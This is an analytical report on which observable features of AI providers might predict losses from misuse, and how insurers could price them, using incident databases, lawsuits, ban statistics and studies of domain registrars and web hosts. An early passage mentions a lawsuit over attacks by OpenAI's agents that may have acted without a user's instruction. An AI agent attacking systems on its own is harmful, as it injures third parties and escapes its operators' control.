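# Which Observable Features of AI Providers Predict Losses from Misuse

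## What misuse losses are and how an insurer would price them

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as by writing a phishing email or building malware. Accidents and malfunctions don't count as misuse, because nobody intends the harm. A provider is a company that develops an AI model (a developer), offers a product built on one (a deployer), or does both. A misuse loss is the monetary value of the harm that misuse causes. An insurer, regulator or investor who wants to charge providers for these losses has to predict which providers' systems will lead to larger ones.

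Misuse can be hard to distinguish from malfunction. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, September 2026) reports a suit against OpenAI over attacks by its agents. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The damage counts as a misuse loss only if a user told the agents to attack. This distinction matters for prediction because checking customers' identities can stop a malicious customer but not a faulty agent.

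An insurer starts with exposure, the amount of activity that could lead to a loss. Car insurers count years on the road, and an insurer of AI providers would count users, messages or API calls (requests that other software sends to the model). Frequency is the number of losses per unit of exposure, and severity is the size of each loss. In an invented example, one car in twenty has a claim each year and the average claim costs $8,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × $8,000 = $400 per car per year, and the premium has to cover that plus expenses and a margin.

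The insurer then adjusts the premium for features it can observe, such as the driver's age or the readings of a device that records hard braking. Each of these features is a rating factor, and the insurer multiplies the base premium by a number called the factor's relativity. If drivers with the device turn out to cost the insurer 20% less, the relativity is 0.8, and a $400 expected loss becomes $320.

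That 0.8 comes from the claims records of a great many cars. AI providers are few and have no such record. Cyber insurers once had much the same problem. According to LawAI, organizations mostly did not have to report incidents other than breaches of personal data, and they didn't, so insurers could not tell how often attacks happened or what they cost. Trout (2026), who works for an AI insurance start-up, plays down this worry in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He argues that every new risk lacks a loss history, and that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply, which nobody could do with the first nuclear plants. He is right that test results are easier to get for AI, but that doesn't show that they track later losses, as a good rating factor must.

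### A chain of five terms

It helps to split the expected loss into parts that different features might change. The following chain is a device for ordering the evidence and not a formula that insurers use:

*expected loss = attempts at misuse × share that get past controls × added harm the model makes possible × cost of that harm × share of the cost that falls on the provider*

Attempts are the number of times people try to misuse the model in a year, so they grow with exposure. Added harm is the number of harmful events per attempt that gets past the controls, beyond what the same person would have caused with a search engine or a rival's model. Cost is the average monetary value of one such event. Attempts, the share past controls and added harm determine the frequency of losses, while cost and the provider's share determine their severity.

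| Term | Observable feature that should act on it | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at misuse | Identity checks and limits on access | 2,000 a year |
| Share that get past controls | Safeguard test results; way of releasing the model | 25% |
| Added harm | Capability evaluation results | 0.04 extra frauds per attempt that gets through |
| Cost of that harm | Speed of response to abuse reports | $50,000 per fraud |
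| Share that falls on the provider | Law, contracts, and records that tie the harm to the provider | 5% |

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with a dangerous task. A safeguard test measures how well the refusals, filters and monitoring around the model withstand attempts to misuse it. The way a model is released matters because it affects whether the provider can filter and log its use. The provider can do both under hosted access, where the model runs on its own servers, but not when people download an open-weight model and run it elsewhere.

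The invented values describe a provider with two million users, one in a thousand of whom tries to use the model for phishing fraud each year. Of the 2,000 attempts, 500 get past the controls. Those 500 lead to 20 frauds that would not otherwise have happened, which cost the victims $1,000,000 in total. The provider pays $50,000 of that, or 2.5 cents per user.

Suppose the provider then starts checking identities, and attempts fall by half, to 1,000. The people who give up at an identity check are probably the casual ones, and those who remain may be better at getting round the other controls. If the share of attempts that get through rises from 25% to 40%, the 1,000 attempts yield 400 successes and 16 frauds, and the provider's expected loss is $40,000. The right relativity is then 0.8. An insurer that gave a 50% discount because attempts had halved would collect $25,000 against $40,000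 of expected losses.

So a feature that acts mainly on one term can also change the others, and an estimate of its effect on attempts alone will mislead. Multiplying the terms' averages also gives the right answer only if the terms do not vary together, and they may, because a small group of skilled criminals could account for both the successes and the expensive cases. An insurer would do better to calculate the chain separately for each kind of misuse and add up the results. Fraud involves many attempts at modest cost. Help with a biological weapon might involve a handful of attempts in a decade and a cost far greater than all other losses, so that a small error about added harm would outweigh whatever the insurer had learned about fraud.

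### Insured loss and social loss

In the example, the total harm, or social loss, is $1,000,000, of which the provider must pay $50,000, the insured or liability loss. An insurer can stay in business by predicting only the liability loss, but a regulator presumably cares about the other $950,000 as well.

A provider's share can be small for reasons unrelated to safety. The victim of a phishing email seldom knows whether a model wrote it, or which one. Even if the victim can trace the email, there may be no rule that requires the provider to pay. The provider may also not have the money. Trout points out that a large enough catastrophe would leave an AI company insolvent, and victims or taxpayers would cover the rest. Conversely, a court could award damages for an entire injury to which the model added only a little, and the provider would then pay more than 100% of the added cost.

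A safety measure can therefore move the social loss and the provider's own loss in opposite directions. Identity checks and logs deter some criminals, but they also help victims and prosecutors tie a crime to a provider. Suppose identity checks cut the imaginary provider's social loss from $1 million to $800,000, but better records raise its share of that loss from 5% to 8%. It now expects to pay $64,000 instead of $50,000, so an insurer with perfect information would charge it more even though it has become safer. A developer of open-weight models might be in the opposite position, because it has no logs of what people do with downloaded copies.

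Trout describes a real case of this gap between claims and harm in cyber insurance, where insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This makes the insurer less likely to pay a claim but makes another breach more likely. Trout proposes addressing the problem through public policy, with disclosure rules, clearer assignment of liability and, for catastrophes, liability without proof of fault. Until such policies exist, a feature that predicts claims well may still be a poor predictor of harm.

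### Who pays now

American law leaves the provider's share of losses very uncertain. The Trump administration has recently backed liability as a substitute for new safety rules, as Eastland reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new regulation, and the president has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of control. On October 9, 2026, after the AI company Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new AI task force told developers to report and remedy incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences.

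It is still unclear who would have to pay for these losses. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough, and that few precedents establish who must pay or how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it is unsettled whether companies must secure their models against contributing to harm or whether users share responsibility for what they instruct. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has leaned toward holding whoever gives the instructions responsible, whether developer or user. For deliberate misuse, that would often be the criminal, who may be abroad or penniless. An underwriter can conclude little more than that the provider's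 share of liability will probably rise from a low level.

A coalition of state attorneys general opened an investigation into a wide range of OpenAI's activities in June 2026, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are also suing the company. Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, writes in Tufts Now that makers of language models have been accused of helping people commit suicide, or even murder, by failing to put proper safeguards in place. Most of this is not misuse in the sense used here, and only the murder accusations come close. Even a large judgment against OpenAI would therefore provide little evidence of what a provider owes the victims of a fraud or a cyberattack.

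Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the fullest account of how a provider sees its own position. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed it on October 26, as a company must before first selling stock to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the listed risks include misuse for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, along with misuse in biology that could do greater harm. Anthropic warns that for a catastrophic incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity. Companies about to sell shares have good reason to list whatever might go wrong, since shareholders can sue over a danger left out. The warning therefore shows that Anthropic thinks the possible shortage of insurance capacity is worth disclosing, but gives no estimate of how likely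 a catastrophic loss is.

The filing also bears on how contracts divide the cost. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic discloses uncapped indemnities. These are promises to cover another party's losses without an upper limit, typically what a customer has to pay when someone sues it. AI vendors also use liability caps to push the remaining risk down to the businesses that deploy their models, and from there to consumers, according to CSIS. But Anthropic concedes that its caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what its agents do, according to Free Press Journal, citing Reuters. A cap also binds only those who signed the contract, so it doesn't bind third parties such as the target of a phishing email.

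The largest bill so far is the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors who had sued over the use of their books, which was not a misuse claim. Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full amount. According to CSIS, OpenAI's cover reportedly stops at around $300 million, a fifth of that settlement. Catastrophic misuse would add accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. A trick that defeats the safeguards of a widely used model may work in hundreds of products built on it, and an insurer covering many of the companies that deploy those products would face all their claims together.

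### Exclusions and explicit cover

Most business policies now in force date from before insurers gave generative AI much thought. They do not mention it, so they may cover it by default, which the trade calls silent cover. Since January 2026 US insurers have had standard wording to end this. ISO, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafted three optional endorsements, or clauses that amend a policy, and Carrier Management sets out what each removes for harm arising out of generative AI:

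- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability cover.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for products and completed work.

The insurer Berkley has gone further with what it calls an absolute exclusion, for policies that protect directors and officers, professional services and fiduciaries.

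State regulators have approved more than 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damage, CSIS writes, citing a report in The Information, and more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show that it has done so. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Carrier Management that nobody will know how widely insurers apply the exclusions until policies come up for renewal, and that no leading case yet shows how courts will read them. The exclusions will be hard to apply to misuse because, as Wolff observes in Tufts Now, it can be difficult to prove whether AI played any part in a cyberattack or in writing a piece of malware. That difficulty, which keeps victims from suing the provider, may also keep insurers from invoking their exclusions.

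There is a small market for insurance that names AI explicitly. CFC, a specialty insurer, added such cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. According to CSIS, limits reach at most $25–50 million per policyholder. Such cover can have little to do with misuse. The Munich Re policy pays when the tool performs badly, but a model can cause misuse losses by performing well, as when it writes a convincing phishing email.

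CSIS blames the thin market mostly on insurers not knowing which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether they have the controls they claim. Trout thinks a market can function without much of this information. Cyber insurers have made money using crude proxies such as company size, scale of deployment and economic sector, and a premium based on these still rises with activity, which discourages some recklessness. But two providers with the same number of users would pay the same premium even if one let through ten times as many misuse attempts as the other.

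## What the record of incidents, lawsuits and abuse reports can measure

To tell those two providers apart, an insurer would need to know how many losses each had caused, and nobody keeps that count. The existing records were made for other purposes: databases of AI incidents reported in the news, databases of lawsuits, providers' figures on the accounts they ban, and government statistics on fraud. To be useful for pricing, a record must name the provider and state the harm in money. Hardly any of the misuse entries in these records do both.

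### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm involving AI, which anyone can submit, and its editors merge reports of the same event into one numbered entry. By September 2026, the entry numbers on its front page had reached 1697. An event is included only if someone notices it, suspects AI and tells a journalist, and someone submits the resulting story. The database therefore easily picks up a deepfake of a prime minister but probably misses a pensioner's loss of $3,000 to a well-written, AI-generated email.

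Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a research organization, examined this database for *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026). They found 713 public incidents involving generative AI, and 599 of them (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes, according to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. That category covers false content as well as deceptive content, so it could include a chatbot's mistakes, and 84% should not be read as the share due to misuse. Fake videos are also more visible to people than other kinds of misuse, such as help with malware. MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify incidents, tags only about half as intentional, though it covers every kind of AI, not just generative AI.

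Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents by hand from this database and a similar one, AIAAIC. They found that malicious use was common and that most incidents harmed people other than the user. But an incident in their data isn't necessarily a loss, because they assumed the worst case when a report didn't establish whether anyone had come to harm. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the decision as wrong. That assumption may suit their purpose of cataloguing risks, but an insurer can't price an assumed harm as if it had happened.

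The entries also differ greatly in size. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes incident 1236, a network of investment scams that has reportedly operated in many countries since about 2020. Incident 1246 is an attempt to trick DNB Bank into a multi-million-dollar transfer with live deepfakes of its chief executive and chief financial officer. The bank says it recognized and stopped the attempt. Each counts as one incident, although the first probably has many victims and the second cost the bank nothing.

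Most entries don't identify the provider. In a count of 2025 incidents by the news site Cybernews, most named no tool, TechRound reports. ChatGPT appeared in 35, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. Even these include copyright disputes and mental health cases. Sometimes the developer field contains only a generic class, so an insurer can't link the incident to a company. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Image generation technology developers* page lists the case of a Texas high school student who allegedly made fake nudes of seven classmates.

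### Lawsuits and insurance claims

A lawsuit at least names a defendant, and some lawsuits end in a payment. Romanosky and Robinson also looked at 249 suits over generative AI in George Washington University's Database of AI Litigation. Hinton reports that 150 of these, or 60%, concerned intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models. Like the authors' suit that Anthropic settled, these cases aren't about anyone's misuse of a model. Most of the known incidents, by contrast, involve deepfakes and misinformation.

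*Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, by Hill and Pocock, gives a larger count of more than 700 US suits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re produced the paper with MIT and Testudo, a company that sells AI liability insurance. Filings grew by 59% from 2023 to 2024 and by 137% the year after. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases and copyright claims 11.2%. Another 10.2% were personal injury claims tied to privacy violations and the misuse of personal data, which differs from misuse of a model.

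Patents and copyright together make up 23% of this count, while RAND puts intellectual property and training at 60%, so the two almost certainly cover different sets of cases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) started from the same university database as RAND, removed four duplicates and kept 217 cases that matched certain tags or keywords, such as "GPT" or "deepfake". The number of AI lawsuits therefore depends heavily on who sorts the cases. Hinton reports that RAND names fraud and deception from malicious use as one of six root causes across its incidents and lawsuits, but the 60% figure doesn't show how many of the remaining suits fall into that category.

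Filings are allegations, and their number rises when lawyers find a promising legal theory, even if harm has not. Counting only what judges decide would remove some weak claims. *Visible to the Court* (2026) does this by examining the harms that US federal courts address in their opinions. But a case that settles early may never produce an opinion, and providers are likely to settle the cases they expect to lose.

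Insurance claims would be a better measure still, because insurers know what they paid. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk in Allianz's annual survey, yet AI isn't among the top 20 causes in the claims data. Allianz says claims handlers put most AI losses under cyber, directors' liability or product liability, and most insurers have no system for tracking them. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's AI claims center, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg." He may be right, but his evidence is that the losses are hard to see, which doesn't establish how large they are.

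### Banned accounts and fraud statistics

Abuse figures that providers publish can always be matched to a provider. Anthropic reports how many accounts it bans. OpenAI reports, under the European Union's Digital Services Act, how many notices about content it receives and how many moderation measures it takes on its own initiative. Both also publish counts of child-abuse reports. None of these figures gives losses in money. A ban may come before any harm or long after it, and one determined criminal can account for dozens of bans.

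The totals also change for reasons unrelated to abuse. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a feature that let users make shared chats discoverable, and removed the existing links in bulk. Those removals made up more than 80% of the moderation measures the company took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues excluded them from their analysis, but anyone comparing the raw totals would have mistaken them for a rise in abuse.

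Fraud statistics record how much money victims lost, but not which AI provider's system was used. The US Federal Trade Commission put losses from impersonation scams at $2.95 billion in 2024. Alan Gray's *AI as an Emerging Tort Risk* uses this figure as an indicator of harm, but it covers scams with and without AI. If AI played a part in 10% of those losses, the AI-related total is $295 million, and if it played a part in half, nearly $1.5 billion. Adding an "AI was involved" box to the complaint form would help only a little, because victims would tick it only when they recognized the AI. They would report a cloned voice that they later realized was fake, but not an email that they still believe a person wrote.

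### An index of incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues have made the most careful attempt to combine these records. They wanted an equivalent for AI of deaths per mile driven, and built one index of incidents and one of usage for the years 2023 to 2025. Their incident index has four parts:

| Series | What it counts | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Press-reported incidents involving generative or frontier AI | Depends on media attention |
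| OpenAI | Average of EU notices, its own moderation measures and child-abuse reports | EU figures begin in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Average of banned accounts and child-abuse reports | No ban figures for 2023; a projection fills part of 2024 |
| Lawsuits | 173 suits filed from 2023 to 2025 | Mostly US civil cases; includes copyright |

The usage index has five parts: monthly users of Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the number of tokens (fragments of text or other data) that models process, and companies' spending on API access. Trout and colleagues count API spending twice because the other four mostly reflect consumers. They divide each series by its 2023 value, so that every series starts at 1, and then average them.

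By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 and the usage index was 19.26. Their ratio was 0.196, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

To see whether one series was responsible for this result, Trout and colleagues recalculated the indices leaving out one series at a time. The incident index ranged from 2.54 (without OpenAI's figures) to 5.94 (without the AI Incident Database), and the usage index from 15.13 to 33.58. The ratio stayed between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. They also left out each possible pair of series, and the ratio fell in 35 of 36 cases. The exception was leaving out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, so that only the companies' own disclosures remained. The incident index then rises to 145.8, because those disclosures contain almost no data for 2023, the base year.

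The calculation behind the ranges must involve some step beyond a simple average, perhaps an adjustment for series with no 2023 figure. Four positive numbers that average 3.77 add up to 15.08, so any three of them can average at most 5.03, but the index without the AI Incident Database is 5.94. The top of the usage range is too high in the same way. The discrepancy probably doesn't reverse the trend, since press-reported incidents only about doubled while API spending grew 25-fold, but it makes the 80% figure hard to rely on.

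Leaving out one series at a time can't detect an error that several series share. Journalists lose interest in incidents as they become routine, and lawsuits arrive years after the events, so both series could undercount 2025. Undercounting could explain the whole decline only if the share of incidents recorded had fallen to about a fifth of its 2023 level. That would be a large drop, but perhaps not an absurd one given that usage grew 19-fold. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the effect of greater media attention.

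They also acknowledge that the incident index has weak construct validity, meaning it may not measure what it is meant to. It adds together harms that happened, harms that a provider prevented and harms that a plaintiff alleges. Most of the lawsuits and many of the press reports have nothing to do with misuse. Three annual data points are too few to establish a trend statistically.

A more basic limitation for an insurer is that the index produces one number a year for the whole industry. Only two providers contribute disclosures, and they disclose different things. The index counts Google's Gemini toward usage but includes no Google disclosures in its count of incidents. An insurer therefore can't use it to tell whether OpenAI's models cause more losses per user than Anthropic's or Google's.

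### Detection bias

Suppose two providers each have a million users, including 1,000 trying to commit fraud. Provider A invests in monitoring and catches and bans 600 of them, while Provider B catches and bans 200. A's published figures will show three times as much abuse as B's. But 400 fraudsters remain on A's system and 800 on B's, so if only the uncaught ones do harm, A's users cause half as much. An insurer who set premiums by the number of bans would charge A more than B and give A a reason to stop looking for fraud. Statisticians call this problem detection bias. The recorded rate of abuse is the true rate multiplied by the share detected, so the true rate can't be worked out from the published figure alone.

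The same problem affects comparisons of one provider over time. OpenAI's combined moderation figure grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. Trout and colleagues calculate that recorded abuse per message therefore fell by 12.5%. True abuse per message could have fallen or risen, because the published figures don't rule out a change in the share of abuse that OpenAI caught. Suppose it caught 50% in 2024. True abuse per message then fell by 27% if OpenAI caught 60% in 2025, but rose by 9% if it caught 40%.

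An outside auditor could correct for differences in detection effort by judging a random sample of each provider's conversations by the same standard, but misuse is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 involves fraud, a sample of 100,000 contains about ten cases, and chance alone could easily make that five or fifteen. The auditor could instead compare two independent searches. Suppose the provider's monitoring finds 600 fraudsters, the auditor's own method finds 300, and 180 are on both lists. The auditor has then found 180 of the provider's 600, or 30%, which suggests that its 300 are 30% of a total of 1,000. This estimate is too low if skilled criminals evade both methods, which seems likely. Sampling also measures attempted misuse, not losses, and it can't reach copies of an open-weight model that run on other people's computers.

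Victim surveys don't depend on the provider's monitoring. A survey of randomly chosen adults would find frauds that nobody reported to the police and record how much each victim lost, but it can't show which model the criminal used. And if one adult in 1,000 lost money to AI-assisted fraud last year, a survey of 10,000 people would find about ten of them, too few to divide among providers even if the victims knew which model was used.

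Tracing from the harm back to the tool is the only one of these methods that links a loss to a provider. Investigators would take a sample of confirmed frauds or malware attacks and look for the model behind each one, using seized computers, watermarks in generated images or matches with providers' logs. But they will succeed more often with providers that keep good logs, so this method has its own detection bias. If they trace 25 of 100 frauds to provider A and 15 to provider B, and can't trace the other 60, A's true share could be anywhere from 25% to 85%, and B's from 15% to 75%. Ranking the two on the traced cases alone would assume that the untraced ones divide in the same way.

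Even tracing a loss to a model may not settle who pays for it. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* notes that everyone from the developer to the end user may dispute responsibility. Tracing would still help with prediction, because a model's features can only explain losses that somebody has linked to the model.

### How many losses a comparison needs

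Suppose all these problems were solved, and an insurer had an accurate count of misuse losses for two groups of accounts with equal exposure, only one of which faces identity checks. If the checks cut the loss rate by 30%, how many losses must the insurer see to show that they did?

The usual standard has two parts. The test should have a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists (5% significance), and an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real (80% power). Together they require the true difference to be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power. For two counts *a* and *b* with equal exposure, the natural logarithm of their ratio has a standard error of roughly

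*√(1/a + 1/b)*

A 30% reduction is a ratio of 0.7, whose logarithm is −0.357. The standard error therefore has to be no more than 0.357 / 2.8, or about 0.127. Counts of 150 and 105 just achieve this, since √(1/150 + 1/105) = 0.127. The insurer needs about 255 losses in all. Large effects take fewer and small ones take many more:

| Reduction in loss rate | Losses without the feature | Losses with it | Total |
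|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 25 | 74 |
| 30% | 150 | 105 | 255 |
| 10% | 1,493 | 1,343 | 2,836 |

The public record falls far short of this. Claude and Gemini each had 11 named incidents in 2025. Even if every one were a misuse loss and the two models had equal exposure, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their rates would run from about 0.43 to 2.3, so either model could be more than twice as risky as the other.

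The 255 losses also have to be independent. If 51 criminal groups cause five losses each, the insurer's evidence is closer to 51 independent losses than to 255. A single trick for getting past a model's safeguards, shared on a forum, could link even more losses.

The calculation covers only how often losses occur, but an insurer's costs also depend on the size of each loss, and a few losses may be far larger than the rest. If the standard deviation of loss size is three times the average, showing a 30% difference in total cost takes roughly ten times as many losses, or about 2,550.

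Loss data can become outdated while an insurer waits for more to accumulate. Trout and colleagues write that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months, and they expect models based on past losses to lag behind. At that pace, three years of data would span nine doublings, and the oldest losses would come from systems that hardly resemble those the insurer now covers.

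### A handful of providers

The two groups of accounts compared so far differ only in the identity check, but real providers differ in many other ways. Suppose that provider A, which checks identities, has 105 losses, and provider B, which doesn't, has 150. The insurer can conclude that A has a lower loss rate, but not that the checks are the reason, because A may also serve mostly businesses, refuse more requests or answer abuse reports faster. Another 10,000 losses from the same two providers would make the insurer more certain of the difference between them but wouldn't help it identify the cause.

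For a feature that belongs to the whole provider, the sample size is the number of providers, which is very small. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. Suppose there were six of similar size, and the three that checked identities had the three lowest loss rates. No result could favor the checks more. There are 20 ways to choose three providers out of six, so if the checks did nothing, this pattern would still appear by chance one time in 20, and the opposite pattern would appear just as often. A test for a difference in either direction would therefore give a probability of 10%, which is too high to meet the 5% standard for statistical significance.

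Adding features to a formula makes it easier to fit past losses by chance. A formula with a base rate and four features has five unknown numbers. With five providers, an insurer can nearly always choose those numbers so that the formula matches every provider's loss rate exactly, even if the features have no effect on losses. The match would not show whether the formula could predict losses at a sixth provider, or at the same five after one of them changed its policy.

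Companies that build products on somebody else's model are a more promising source of data because there are thousands of them. An insurer could compare companies that use the same model but have different controls of their own. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports that these companies barely appear in the data so far, so the comparison would mostly depend on collecting new records.

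A large provider could also run the experiment itself by requiring identity checks for a random half of its new accounts. Both halves would have the same model and monitoring, and the figure of 255 losses would apply directly. The main difficulty is that a criminal who meets a check may keep opening accounts until one doesn't require a check. The losses that the checks seem to prevent would then occur in the unchecked half and make the checks look more effective than they are.

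## Which provider features predict abuse in domain registration, web hosting and cyber insurance

Nobody has published such an experiment on AI providers, but researchers have compared companies' features with abuse or losses in three older industries. Domain registrars and web hosts resemble AI providers in that criminals use their services to harm other people. Cyber insurers' customers are usually the victims, but the insurers have records of claims, which the other two industries lack.

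### Domain registrars

A phishing site needs a web address. One page that imitated Chase Bank used chase03.com, a domain name registered only a day before the page was reported. Phishers buy such names from registrars, companies like GoDaddy or Namecheap. A separate organization, the registry, runs each top-level domain, such as .com or .dk, and can restrict who may register there. Phishing domains soon end up on blocklists, so phishers need a constant supply of new ones and can shop around for them.

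Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025), in *INFERMAL*, examined which offers phishers prefer. They collected phishing addresses from three blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. Many were on hacked sites with innocent owners, so the researchers kept only domains registered within 90 days before the blocklisting and then shut down by a registrar or registry. That left 14,474 domains with usable data, from 31 registrars and 165 top-level domains.

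The researchers recorded 73 features of the offers. About half came from a price-comparison service, and they found most of the others by testing the registrars. For example, they tried to open accounts with an email address that had no "@", and to add the domain name "facebook-login-page" to a shopping cart. They then merged or dropped features until 14 predictors remained.

Their unit of analysis is a registrar paired with a top-level domain, because prices and rules depend on both. The pair with the most phishing was .top at the registrar NameSilo, with 1,807 domains. For 1,066 such pairs they fitted a count regression (a negative binomial model, which allows for a few pairs having very high counts):

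*ln(expected phishing domains) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₄x₁₄*

Each *x* is a predictor and each *b* is its coefficient. The coefficient for registration restrictions is −1.0053, so restrictions lower the logarithm of the expected count by 1.0053, which multiplies the count by e^−1.0053 = 0.366. Pairs with restrictions therefore had about 63% fewer phishing domains than otherwise similar pairs. The multiplier has the same form as an insurer's relativity.

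| Feature of the offer | Coefficient | Multiplier | Separates phishing from legitimate domains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| API for registering domains or opening accounts | 1.608 | 5.0 | No |
| Free DNS service (links the name to a server) | 1.113 | 3.0 | No |
| Free web hosting | 0.632 | 1.88 | No |
| Each dollar of discount | 0.398 | 1.49 | Yes |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | 0.261 | 1.30 | No |
| Each dollar on the price | −0.068 | 0.93 | No |
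| Registration restrictions | −1.005 | 0.37 | Yes |
| Email or phone checked before purchase | −1.214 | 0.30 | No |
| Bank transfer accepted | −1.345 | 0.26 | No |
| Free security certificate | −1.669 | 0.19 | No |

The last column comes from a second model, described below. Of the other four predictors, digital wallets and the blocking of suspicious names had no significant effect, and the coefficients for bulk search and for the time phishing domains stayed online were close to zero.

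Nosyk and colleagues associate each dollar of discount with 49% more malicious domains, and each dollar off the price itself with 6.6% more (7.0% using the unrounded coefficient). The 49% is often misquoted as the result for price, and it appears in the study's abstract as the figure for a dollar off registration fees. The estimate for discounts holds price constant, so if the recorded price is what the customer pays, it compares two domains that cost the same, one of them marked down by a dollar from a higher list price. A phisher gains nothing from a higher list price, so the discount may partly reflect something else, such as a registrar's drive to win new customers quickly.

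None of the 14 predictors measures how many domains a registrar sells, which is a bigger problem for an insurer. NameSilo alone accounted for 5,751 (40%) of the phishing domains. If large registrars are more likely to offer an API, the API's multiplier of 5 includes some of the effect of their size. Whether an API is offered also depends mostly on the registrar and not on the pair, so the evidence about it is closer to 31 independent observations than to 1,066.

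The second model controls better for registrar size. Nosyk and colleagues sampled about 15,400 legitimate domains in proportion to registrars' market shares and estimated the odds that a given domain was malicious. A large registrar contributes more legitimate and malicious domains, so its size has little effect on the odds. Only restrictions, which lowered the odds by 19%, and discounts, which raised them by 1.3% per dollar, remained significant. The API, the free services and the email and phone checks no longer made a clear difference. An insurer whose premium already rises with the number of customers should use these smaller figures.

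The study reports a Cox–Snell pseudo R-squared of 0.77 for the first model. This statistic measures how much more probable the features make the observed counts, not the share of variation they explain, so Nosyk and colleagues overstate the result when they say the model explains 77% of the variation in phishing counts. Their output also implies that the 14 features reduce deviance, the distance between a model's predictions and a perfect fit, by about 35% compared with a model with no features. Both figures describe the same six months of data that the researchers used to fit the model, so neither shows how well the features would forecast next year's phishing.

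ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system and paid for the study, later published *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025). It explains that the study's API result, a 401% increase, is a correlation with the other features held constant and doesn't show what an API would do by itself. The data also record only which features a registrar offered and not which ones phishers used. A registrar that accepts Bitcoin may still have sold most of its phishing domains to people who paid with stolen credit cards.

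The same document attributes the 63% reduction to registrars that verify identities, delay registrations or check business customers. But the study's restrictions variable combines proof of identity with 13 other rules, including local presence, membership of a profession and minimum age. The 63% therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of identity checks on AI accounts or anywhere else. ICANN's own comparison of two countries also suggests caution. Denmark's .dk and China's .cn both require identity checks, but .dk has little abuse and .cn remains among the most abused.

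Nosyk and colleagues recount that spammers moved to other top-level domains after the Chinese registry, which runs .cn, demanded formal documents and raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10. An insurer of the registry would have received fewer claims, but much of the spam presumably continued elsewhere.

### Web hosting and the size of the company

In 2013 the security company McAfee ranked the Netherlands third in the world for hosting the servers that control networks of hijacked computers. A news organization called the country a paradise for cybercriminals, and the issue reached parliament. The Dutch hosting association objected that the Netherlands just has a lot of hosting.

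Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues (2017), in *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?*, tested this kind of objection on 45,358 hosting companies worldwide. They counted the phishing domains on each company's network in 2015 and tried to explain the counts without any information about security. The number of internet addresses assigned to a company explained 22% of the variation. Adding the number of addresses that host websites raised this to 65%, adding the number of domains raised it to 83%, and adding the share of domains on shared servers, a sign of cheap hosting, raised it to 84%.

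An insurer therefore has to account for exposure first, and has to choose its measure of exposure carefully. Assigned addresses were a poor measure because broadband companies hold huge blocks of them but host few websites. Abuse also did not rise in proportion to size. In the model with assigned addresses alone, having ten times as many addresses was associated with only 3.3 times as many phishing domains. Dividing abuse by addresses would have made the larger company look three times as safe. Measuring an AI provider's exposure by users, messages or API calls could give equally different results.

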